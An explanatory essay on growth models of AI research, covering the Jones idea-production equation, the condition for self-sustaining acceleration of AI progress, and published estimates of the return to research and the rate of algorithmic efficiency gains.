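# Fitting Economic Growth Models of AI Research to Data

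## The growth equation behind models of AI research, and what it means to fit one

A growth model is a small set of equations that relate an economy's inputs, such as labour and machines, to its output, and trace how both change over time. In one family of these models, researchers produce new ideas, and the stock of ideas affects how easily they find the next ones. Economists developed this family to explain why rich countries keep getting richer. In the last few years, economists and AI forecasters have applied it to AI research, because AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI systems. They want to know whether each improvement helps enough with the next to make progress speed up, or whether progress would slow down as the easy improvements run out.

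Most models of this kind share one equation and a handful of parameters. Whether AI progress accelerates in them depends on the values of those parameters, and fairly small differences can change the answer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the values are and how to measure them.

### How economists model the production of ideas

Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of most goods. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) gives the example of a computer chip design. To double its output of chips, a firm has to double its factories and workers, but it can use the same design in every factory. If it also gets a better design, output more than doubles. Similarly, once someone at a company finds a better way of training an AI model, every later training run can use it.

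The models describe these relations with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output from a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one per cent more researchers yield 0.6 per cent more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.6. When an elasticity is constant, the output is proportional to the input raised to the power of the elasticity, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies yearly discoveries by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

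The standard equation for ideas goes back to Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Training compute is the computing power spent on a model's final training. If a new method reaches last year's performance with half the computing power, A has doubled. R is research input, the combined effort that goes into AI research, and dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time. The constant δ only sets the units, so λ and β determine the model's qualitative behaviour.

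The first of these, λ, is the elasticity of discovery with respect to research input at a given moment. It is usually below one because teams working in parallel may chase the same improvement, and later teams may take less promising projects than the first. Doubling research input doubles the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but raises it by only about a third if λ is 0.4.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, or the pace of software progress, as δ R^λ A^(−β). If β is above zero, the same research effort yields a smaller percentage gain as A rises. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate from a fixed research effort by about 29 per cent.

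People describe this, somewhat imprecisely, as ideas getting harder to find. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. Jones writes the exponent on A as φ, equal to 1−β here, which is positive in the first case and negative in the second. With β at 0.5, φ is also 0.5, so researchers add more to A in absolute terms as A grows, but not enough to maintain the same percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged this in a 2017 working paper, conceding that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

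Many earlier growth models set β to zero, which implies that a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth at a constant rate forever, and that a growing number should speed growth up. Jones pointed out in 1995 that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found research productivity falling everywhere they looked. For Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

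Steady growth is still possible with β above zero, as long as research input keeps rising. The growth rate of A itself changes at the proportional rate λ g(R) − β g(A), where g(R) and g(A) are the growth rates of research input and of algorithmic efficiency. When the two terms cancel, both quantities grow at constant rates, a state that economists call a balanced growth path. On such a path

g(A) / g(R) = λ/β = r

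The ratio r, the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If a field's research input doubled twice in a period while its efficiency doubled once, r is 0.5. Researchers can calculate r from these two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately. This works only on a balanced growth path, and an acceleration caused by AI would depart from such a path.

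### Closing the loop

So far, research input R has come from outside the equation. It rises when a laboratory hires people or buys chips. AI changes this because better algorithms produce more capable models, which do some of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) works out how strong this loop has to be before progress becomes self-sustaining.

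If algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by one per cent while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay the same, the pace of discovery, dA/dt, changes by two routes. The direct route, already in the Jones equation, changes dA/dt by 1−β per cent. The other route runs through the capability of AI models, C. Capability rises by ε(C,A) per cent, where ε(C,A) is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. Each one per cent rise in capability raises research input, R, by ε(R,C) per cent, and each one per cent rise in research input raises dA/dt by λ per cent. This second route therefore raises dA/dt by λ × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) per cent.

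For the growth rate of A to rise, dA/dt has to go up by more than A did, that is, by more than one per cent. So the condition is:

(1 − β) + λ × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Subtract 1−β from both sides, divide by β, and it becomes:

(λ/β) × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

In words, the product of three quantities must exceed one: the return to research, the elasticity of research input with respect to capability, and the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. The division assumes that β is positive. If β were negative, algorithms would improve at an accelerating pace even without help from AI, and historical studies of software show no evidence of this.

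When the product is below one, each round of improvement brings a smaller percentage gain than the last, so progress continues but its growth rate falls unless somebody adds people or chips. When the product is exactly one, growth is exponential, but any small disturbance would end the exponential growth. When it is above one, the growth rate rises as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

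Capability has no natural unit, so the values of ε(C,A) and ε(R,C) in the condition both depend on how the analyst scores models. Doubling the logarithm of every capability score doubles ε(C,A) and halves ε(R,C), which leaves their product unchanged. An analyst must therefore use the same scale for both, and a value of either one means little by itself.

The other feature is the assumption that an hour of AI effort runs into the same difficulties as an hour of human effort once both are converted into R, the single quantity in which Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI workers and experiments. This lets them take a return to research from a period when humans did nearly all the work and apply it to a future in which AI does much more of it. The assumption may be right, but data from the human period cannot confirm it.

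### A worked example

In the simplest case, research input grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains this case. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, then software improvements that let each chip do the work of twice as many AI researchers double the total research effort. The last two elasticities in the loop condition then multiply to one, leaving only the return to research, r. Progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below one.

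The growth rate of A in this case is proportional to A^(λ−β). If β = 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7 per cent when λ = 0.6 (a factor of 2^0.1) and lowers it by about 7 per cent when λ = 0.4 (a factor of 2^(−0.1)). The table below shows both cases, and the one between them, from an arbitrary starting point at which efficiency is growing fast enough to triple in a year.

| λ | β | Return to research, r | Growth rate with each doubling of A | Time for ten doublings of A |
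|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | rises about 7% | 4.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | stays the same | 6.3 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | falls about 7% | 9.1 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement, so even the slowest row describes a great deal of progress. The rows diverge later. In the first row, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, which means A reaches infinity in the equation a little over nine years from the start. Nobody expects this to actually happen, because something outside the equation would limit growth first. By that time, the growth rate in the last row has halved, and it keeps falling.

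The growth rate in the first row rises slowly at first. After a year it is only about 12 per cent higher than at the start, a change that measurement error could easily hide. A product slightly above one might therefore be hard to tell from a product slightly below one for quite some time.

In this example, r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the individual values of λ and β. A model with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25 has the same return of 1.2 as the first row, but its growth rate rises by only about 3.5 per cent with each doubling.

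Epoch AI's version of the example defines efficiency as how much research AI workers produce with a given amount of computing power. In the Jones equation above, A is how efficiently a developer can train a model. The two often improve together because many techniques help with both, but they can improve at different rates. Applying the example to training efficiency therefore also requires assuming that research input grows as fast as training efficiency does.

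### Why an acceleration might not last

The loop condition can hold this year and fail three years from now, because the elasticities may change. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which growth speeds up and then fades. A training process has two necessary steps whose compute requirements add up, and AI helps to improve only one of them. The gains are large at first, but once the improved step needs almost no compute, the other step accounts for nearly all that remains, and further work on the first achieves almost nothing. A low ceiling has a similar effect. If a piece of code already gets half of the theoretical maximum out of a chip, improving the code can at most double its performance.

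Efficiency, A, might also go on accelerating while capability, C, barely rose, if models approached some ceiling on what they could do. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI might become very good at optimising algorithms but improve much more slowly at the wider range of work that the economy pays for. Their condition could then hold for algorithms while economic growth carried on much as before.

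A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better software alone, on a fixed stock of computing hardware. AI progress could also accelerate because more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which raise capability again. That could count as self-sustaining, since the AI's own earnings pay for the chips, but it would not be a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the unqualified term "intelligence explosion" for capability that reaches infinity in finite time. Any product above one eventually leads to this if the elasticities are constant, but may not if they decline.

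### Three kinds of compute

Talk of "compute" in this debate can mean three different things, and they enter the model in different places.

Training compute, already part of the definition of A, is the computing power used in the final training of a model. A common simplification is that capability depends only on the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling either has the same effect. If that holds, an analyst can infer ε(C,A) from the relation between training compute and capability, which is much easier to observe. This inference fails if some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them, so if compute is fixed, capability stops rising no matter how much the algorithms improve.

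Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use for trial runs and tests. It affects research input, R, because someone with an idea for a better training method normally has to try it out, often several times and at several sizes. Inference compute is the computing power used to run trained models, which in these growth models usually means running them as research workers. It also affects R, through the amount of AI labour.

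A laboratory with a fixed number of chips must divide them among the three uses, and better software does not help each use equally. It may allow many more AI workers to run on the same chips without reducing the computing power that a large experiment needs. Epoch AI raises this objection to its own example, noting that the simple model overstates the case for an acceleration if progress depends on experiments as well as on thinking and software improvements do little to reduce the computing power that experiments need. In the loop condition, a shortage of computing power for experiments would appear as a decline in ε(R,C), meaning that more capable AI would add less and less to research once the AI workers were all waiting for test results.

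### From Good's argument to a parameter

The idea is much older than the equation. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass every human intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". But the explosion is not certain, because it depends on β. If each improvement is sufficiently harder to find than the last, progress can still slow down even when machines design machines.

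Later writers came closer to treating this as a question of magnitude. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers set out a "proportionality thesis", which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham's 2026 survey, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In a growth model, this is an assumption about an elasticity. In 2013, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recast Good's argument as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", and described it as an open problem.

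Aghion, Jones and Jones gave the question its present form in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which circulated in 2017. They put AI into the equation for producing ideas by splitting research into many tasks, some of which machines can do. As long as the tasks are poor substitutes for one another and people still have to do some of them, the tasks left to people limit total research output. In their model, a single burst of automation raises the level of technology but doesn't permanently change its growth rate if φ is below one. Continuing automation raises the growth rate, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer remaining tasks.

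Under full automation, by contrast, machines do every research task and the equation becomes dA/dt = K A^φ, where K is the stock of capital. For any φ above zero, output then reaches infinity in finite time. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type II" growth explosion, as opposed to a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates increase without limit but remain finite at every date. The Type II result depends on capital accumulation, because in their model a richer economy accumulates more machines, which then do more research. If K is fixed, the same equation gives a falling growth rate for any φ below one, so the result does not establish that software alone could produce an explosion.

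In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Davidson (2023) assumes that capabilities rise continuously with more training compute and better algorithms, and asks how fast AI would pass through the range around human level. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where visitors can enter their own parameter values. This is a sensible way to present a model whose parameter values nobody has established, but two visitors can get quite different forecasts and have no way to determine which is better.

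The phrase "recursive self-improvement" has come to mean several things. Two of the September paper's co-authors sort the uses in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the phrase to any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Others apply it only when the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *When AI builds itself*, a report from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that this has not happened yet. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* traces an older, narrower sense to Yudkowsky's writing of 2008, where the phrase meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on.

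Under the loop condition, feedback of any size requires only that the product be greater than zero, which almost everyone agrees it is, while faster-than-exponential growth requires it to exceed one. Full autonomy is the separate question of whether research could continue without human researchers. Progress could slow even after AI took over all of AI research, if ideas got harder to find quickly enough, and it could accelerate while people were still doing part of the work. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, and the co-authors stopped using the phrase as a technical term.

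### What it means to fit such a model

Once a model reduces to a few parameters, the next step is to fit it, which means finding the values that match what has happened. People use "fit" loosely, for at least three levels of evidence.

The weakest form of fitting is calibration. The modeller takes each parameter from a separate outside source, and uses judgement where no source exists. For example, the pace of software progress might come from one study, the growth in staff from another, and the productivity effect of AI from a survey. This is a common and accepted practice in macroeconomics. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their loop condition this way and describe the result as very rough. The weakness is that the sources may cover different years and companies, and may define the same quantity differently. If the modeller multiplies three such numbers, an overestimate in one inflates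 the product, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the error.

In joint estimation, the modeller chooses all the unknown parameters together so that the equations reproduce one body of data as closely as possible. For the AI loop, this would require a record of algorithmic efficiency, researchers, experiment compute, inference compute and capability, all for the same laboratories over the same years. The parameters then have to be consistent with one another, and the fit shows which combinations of values the data can rule out. This only works with enough observations. In four of the areas of software that Epoch AI studied, the data on progress consisted of a single average growth rate. Epoch AI could not check how well the equation fitted in those areas, because a curve with two free parameters can always pass through one point.

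The last standard is to test the model on data that were not used to fit it. A good match with past data is weak evidence when the modeller could adjust the parameters to produce it. A modeller could instead estimate the parameters from observations up to the end of 2024, predict 2025 and 2026, and compare the predictions with what happened. A calibrated model can also be tested this way, and one that passed would deserve more trust than a jointly estimated model that had never been tested.

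Models of AI research need such a test more than most, because people use them to forecast conditions that the data scarcely cover. For nearly all of the period on record, human researchers did almost all the work and research input grew every year. The forecasts concern a time when AI does most of the work, possibly on a stock of chips that has stopped growing. An equation could describe the first situation very well and fail in the second. The simplest alternative to a growth model is a straight line drawn through past progress, with no feedback. The growth model's extra parameters are justified only if it predicts the later observations better than that line does.

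## Estimating the return to research effort from past progress

The return to research, r, is the first of the three factors in the loop condition. Economists usually estimate it by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research input.

### Dividing one growth rate by the other

The division follows from the Jones equation in a few lines. Start from the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g(A) = δ R^λ A^(−β), and take natural logarithms of both sides:

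ln g(A) = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A

The rate at which a logarithm changes over time is a growth rate, so differentiating with respect to time gives

d ln g(A)/dt = λ g(R) − β g(A)

On a balanced growth path the left-hand side is zero, which leaves

r = λ/β = g(A) / g(R)

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this method to the US economy, using data from Bloom and colleagues. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, grew by 1.41 per cent a year, while research input grew by 5.15 per cent. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27.

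The method needs only two averages, which explains its popularity. Cunningham and colleagues use it for their own calibration, where efficiency and research input both triple every year and r is therefore one. But if progress has not settled into a steady pace, the second equation above rearranges to

g(A) / g(R) = r − [d ln g(A)/dt] / [β g(R)]

The ratio overestimates r when progress is slowing down and underestimates it when progress is speeding up. A short record is often not enough to tell which is happening. Erdil and colleagues prove that the ratio is still close to r away from the balanced path if research input keeps rising and λ is large, but it can be badly wrong if λ is small.

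### Separating λ from β

An analyst with measurements of A at many dates can try to estimate the exponents λ and β separately. The logarithmic equation is linear in both, so ordinary linear regression will do as a first attempt. The equation has three unknowns (δ, λ and β), so the analyst needs the growth of A over at least three periods, or four to allow for random noise. Each period must be short enough that research input barely changes within it, and A must rise in every period, because zero and negative growth rates have no logarithm. US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use regression on that data.

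Smooth data cause a worse problem, because if A and R both grow exponentially, their logarithms follow straight lines over time and a regression cannot separate their effects. With equal growth rates, λ = β = 0.4 fits exactly as well as λ = β = 1, so the data determine only the ratio λ/β. Less than perfect correlation helps, though not by much. A correlation of ρ between the two logarithms multiplies the effective sample size for estimating the separate exponents by 1 − ρ². In the US data the correlation is 0.974, which reduces 67 annual observations to the equivalent of about three.

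Maximum likelihood is more flexible. The modeller adds an explicit random element to the Jones equation, which can accommodate bad years and sudden jumps, and then finds the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. However, this requires a lot of data and a correct description of the randomness. Erdil and colleagues found that seemingly minor changes to that description substantially changed the estimates of λ, β and r.

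Their estimates for the US economy are imprecise. The best fit gives λ = 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β = 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. When they refitted the model to 100 random resamplings of the data, λ was negative six times, which would mean that extra researchers slow progress. If we rule out negative values, r is about 0.25, with a tolerable standard error of 0.06. But a standard statistical test could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13). More than sixty years of data therefore give only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity at all, and anyone who believes it did must have other reasons.

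### Computer chess

The one case in software with a good record of past progress is Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers have measured its playing strength after each batch of improvements for more than a decade. Erdil and colleagues used 255 of these measurements. They converted chess ratings into computing power with a known scaling rule, under which a gain of about 99 rating points is equivalent to doubling computing power. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

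The number of tests did not track efficiency closely, so the method could separate the exponents in this case, unlike in the others. It gave λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, both with standard errors below 0.08, and r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate of r is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of one, so a return above one remains quite possible.

Here research input does seem to matter (p = 0.004 against λ = 0). Erdil and colleagues also ran a small version of the test on later data, fitting the model to the first 80 per cent of the record and scoring it on the rest. The later observations were about 16 times as probable under the version with research input as under a version without it, which they describe as a slight advantage. They chose the cut-off so that the part used for fitting included the largest jump in the record, when Stockfish adopted a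 neural network in 2020. Otherwise the comparison would have depended mostly on which version gave the jump a higher probability.

Simply dividing the growth rates from the same data gives a much higher estimate. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and tests by 23 per cent, so r comes out at 2.4, almost three times the better estimate of 0.83. The fitted parameters suggest that this is too high because Stockfish's pace of improvement was temporary, and the division is accurate only if the pace can last. With an r of 0.83, input growth of 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent in the long run.

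Even this estimate has problems. People may run more tests when a project looks promising, in which case expected progress also causes effort, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this. Because every test uses computing power, 0.83 may also be closer to a return on experiments than a return on researchers. The number of experiments can't grow freely on a fixed stock of chips.

### Estimates from a single growth rate

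Only one growth rate is available for each of the other four areas of software, which is too little data for regression or maximum likelihood. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of beliefs about the parameters and narrows it using the available data. Their starting beliefs implied a median r of one and a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 37.5. They then updated on each area's growth rate, measuring research input by the number of distinct authors in OpenAlex, a database of research papers.

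| Area | Time for efficiency to double | r by simple division | r by Bayesian inference (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

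One data point narrowed the range a great deal, which somewhat surprised Erdil and colleagues. But the medians for vision and reinforcement learning barely differ from the ratios given by simple division, partly because the researchers used the ratio to set the time scale of their starting beliefs. They warn that the choice of time scale matters. The Bayesian estimate shows its uncertainty, but it is not really independent of the simpler one.

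Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and the growth rate behind it is poorly supported. Erdil and colleagues derived that rate by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a remark in the abstract of a study of SAT solvers that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, cites the survey for a return of about 1.25 across software and assumes λ = 0.4, which gives β = 0.32. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the survey the most detailed study of the subject to date, but notes that good estimates for frontier AI are hard to get.

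### Language models

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson focused on language models. They consider these more likely than the other algorithms they surveyed to form the basis of a system that automates AI research. They considered two rates for measuring research output. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level had halved about every eight months, but this figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run. The cost of running a model of given ability had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They chose a rate between the two and assumed that training efficiency and running efficiency both double every six months.

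Eth and Davidson measured research input by counting the human researchers in the field. If efficiency doubles every six months, it quadruples every year, so dividing its growth rate by that of the number of researchers gives an r above one as long as the number of researchers grows less than fourfold a year. With an eight-month doubling time, the limit drops to 2.8-fold. They conclude that software has probably outpaced research effort, and that the feedback from AI doing the research would therefore overcome diminishing returns.

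Researchers disagree about the rate of software progress, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that many of the fiercest debates about AI depend on it. The estimated return can be above or below one depending on which study is used. For image recognition, Forethought cites a doubling time of 16 months from work at OpenAI, while Erdil and colleagues used nine months. Using 16 months instead of nine lowers the return for computer vision from 1.45 to about 0.8.

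Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the Bayesian method to language models. They again measured output as an average growth rate of training efficiency, and they measured input as the number of papers that OpenAlex files under both natural language processing and deep learning. Chan and colleagues later described the input as the number of distinct authors instead. The median return was 1.89, with a 90 per cent range of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, using papers on vision and deep learning, the median was 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning had the widest range, from 0.38 to 2.71.

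Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, used these results to estimate how quickly progress might accelerate. They averaged the central estimates for the three areas to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Suppose AI does all the research, efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months, and nothing else slows progress. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster after roughly a year and a half.

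This calculation needs λ and β separately, and a single growth rate contains very little information about either. A λ above one also means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. If λ were 0.4, close to the chess estimate, and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about four and a half years. The forecast could therefore be wrong by a factor of three even if the estimate of r is sound.

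### Counting experiments as an input

Ho and Whitfill were also dissatisfied with paper counts, so they tried a second measure of research input based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. They combined the two by weighting each by its share of the research budget. In a competitive market, if a firm allocates its budget optimally, each share equals the elasticity of research input with respect to that component. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the compute share 59 per cent. Counting only research staff's salaries, adding stock-based pay and using a broader definition of research spending raises the compute share to about 75 per cent, and they settled on 67 per cent.

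In continuous growth rates, research input then grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Training efficiency triples every year, a growth rate of about 1.1, so the return is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Uncertainty about the budget makes little difference, since any compute share between 59 and 75 per cent gives a return between 0.93 and 0.99. The estimate assumes that software has progressed at a constant rate, but Ho and Whitfill suspect that reasoning models may have sped it up.

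A return of 0.96 describes what happens when people and compute both increase. In a software intelligence explosion, only the labour part of research input can grow. To see what this does, Ho and Whitfill assume a standard form known as Cobb-Douglas, in which

R = (experiment compute)^(2/3) × (research labour)^(1/3)

Doubling labour while compute stays fixed now multiplies R by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The return that determines whether progress accelerates is therefore a third of r. The estimates fall from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, and from 0.96 to about 0.32 for the estimate based on OpenAI's inputs. Only the very top of the language-model range stays above one.

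The right size of the cut depends on how easily labour can substitute for experiments, which Cobb-Douglas fixes by assumption. The cut also treats a paper count as a proxy for all research input, both people and compute. If papers track only the number of researchers, and compute grew faster than that number, the original 1.89 was already too high, because it attributes to researchers progress that came from more compute for experiments.

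Chan and colleagues raise a related worry about training compute. Some improvements, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models, bring much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Past estimates may therefore attribute gains to research that were possible only because training runs kept growing. If so, r would be lower than those estimates when compute is fixed or grows slowly.

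### What the input counts miss

An incomplete count of researchers does not bias the estimate if it misses the same fraction every year, because the calculation uses only the count's growth rate. If the number of uncounted researchers grows faster or slower than the number counted, that growth rate will be wrong, and the estimate will be too.

Paper counts miss most of the people who train models inside companies. If company research has grown faster than publishing, as seems likely, paper counts understate the growth of research input and make the estimate of r too high. The effect could be large. If efficiency triples every year, an r of 1.89 corresponds to paper growth of roughly 80 per cent a year, whereas OpenAI's weighted input more than tripled. This difference in input growth is enough to explain the gap between the estimates of 1.89 and 0.96.

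Counting only a laboratory's own inputs has the opposite fault. OpenAI draws on academic research, and Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute have grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. Including academic inputs would show slower input growth, and so a higher estimated return. One counter-argument is that academic ideas may be of limited use to companies because nobody has shown that they work at the scale of frontier models.

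Research in neighbouring fields also makes it hard to decide which papers to count. The transformer relies on residual connections, a technique for training very deep networks that drew heavily on work in computer vision. A count of language papers omits that work, but adding every vision paper would include much research unrelated to language models. The choice matters most in young fields, where a narrow count starts from a very low base and can grow far faster than a broad one. Bloom and colleagues faced the same problem when they considered the falling price of light. They had a good price series but dropped the case because they could not construct a count of research that covered generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

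Erdil and colleagues report that the Jones equation usually doesn't fit significantly better with any of the candidate measures of research input than with research input left out altogether. This makes it hard to choose a measure by comparing fits, even though the right one should in principle fit best.

### The argument for a return above one

Those who think a software intelligence explosion is plausible can reply that the estimates, though poor, are mostly similar. Epoch AI found medians above one in all four areas where it had only a growth rate, and in 2024 considered it very plausible that the return in software exceeds one. Even the chess estimate is about three times the one for the US economy. Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though they acknowledge that the data are limited.

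Some of the omissions also favour this side. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning and better tools for AI agents, so software may have progressed faster than the output measures show. More capable AI might also help research more than a larger number of AI workers would, since many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. On the shortage of experiments, Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need. Researchers may also learn to predict from small experiments what will work in large ones.

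These points are reasonable, but the agreement between areas is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all the estimates above one come from the same procedure, which uses a single growth rate for output, a count of papers or authors for input, and similar priors. An error in any of these would push the estimates for several areas in the same direction. Only chess has enough data to check the shortcut of simple division, which was wrong there by a factor of three. The error may be different in other areas. Epoch AI gives chess the most weight because of its better data, and says that its findings are not strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

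The estimates may also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The number of AI workers that can run on a fixed stock of chips depends on inference efficiency, but the estimates for AI mostly use training efficiency or, for reinforcement learning, the amount of practice a system needs. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how similar the returns to research are for training and inference.

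## Measuring how fast AI software improves

Every estimate of the return to research needs a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency, A, but nobody observes A directly. Analysts can see how well models perform and estimate, less reliably, how much compute was used to train them. Software progress is the part of the improvement in performance that growth in training compute does not explain.

### Software progress as a residual

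Economists measure total factor productivity in much the same way, by subtracting the contribution of labour and capital from the growth in output. They call the remainder the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow. Cunningham and colleagues draw the comparison with AI, where the simplest version is

C = A × T

The analyst picks a scale on which capability, C, would rise in proportion to training compute, T, if software did not change, and then calculates software efficiency, A, as C/T. If capability rises sixfold while compute doubles, software has become three times as efficient.

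The capability measures in common use don't come on such a convenient scale, so the analyst also has to know how strongly the measure responds to compute. Call this elasticity γ, and call the measure Y. If better software and more compute are interchangeable, Y grows at the rate γ × [g(T) + g(A)], which rearranges to

g(A) = g(Y)/γ − g(T)

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied this equation to the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To estimate γ, they needed models that shared software but differed in compute, so they used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within these families, a 1 per cent increase in training compute was associated with a time horizon about 0.45 per cent longer.

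A rough estimate starts from the time horizon, which had doubled every seven months, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing that rate by 0.454 gives 2.62. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, a rate of 1.50, subtracting it leaves about 1.11, so software became roughly three times as efficient each year. Whitfill and colleagues used their own compute data and got 1.27, or 3.5 times a year.

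Dividing by γ magnifies errors. The rough estimate is 4.3 times a year if γ is 0.40 instead of 0.454, and 2.4 times if γ is 0.50. Whitfill and colleagues report a 95 per cent interval of about 1.9 to 37 times a year. Errors in compute estimates also end up in the residual. If a company trained a model with more compute than outsiders believe, the excess will look like better software. Cunningham and colleagues warn that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain.

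### The published rates

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It considers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports its main finding that the compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year. This figure is now historical because the data end before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In one later estimate, the gain from that change alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

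As one would therefore expect, estimates for all stages of training are higher. Besides the 3.5 from Whitfill and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of about ten times a year from Ho's February 2026 Epoch AI article, *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Efficiency gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute for fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
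| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages of training, from time horizons | 2019–2025 | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) |
| Ho, 2026 | All stages of training | Published February 2026 | about 10× | Cited without one |
| Gundlach and colleagues, on prices | Inference cost at a fixed test score | April 2024 – November 2025 | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%) |

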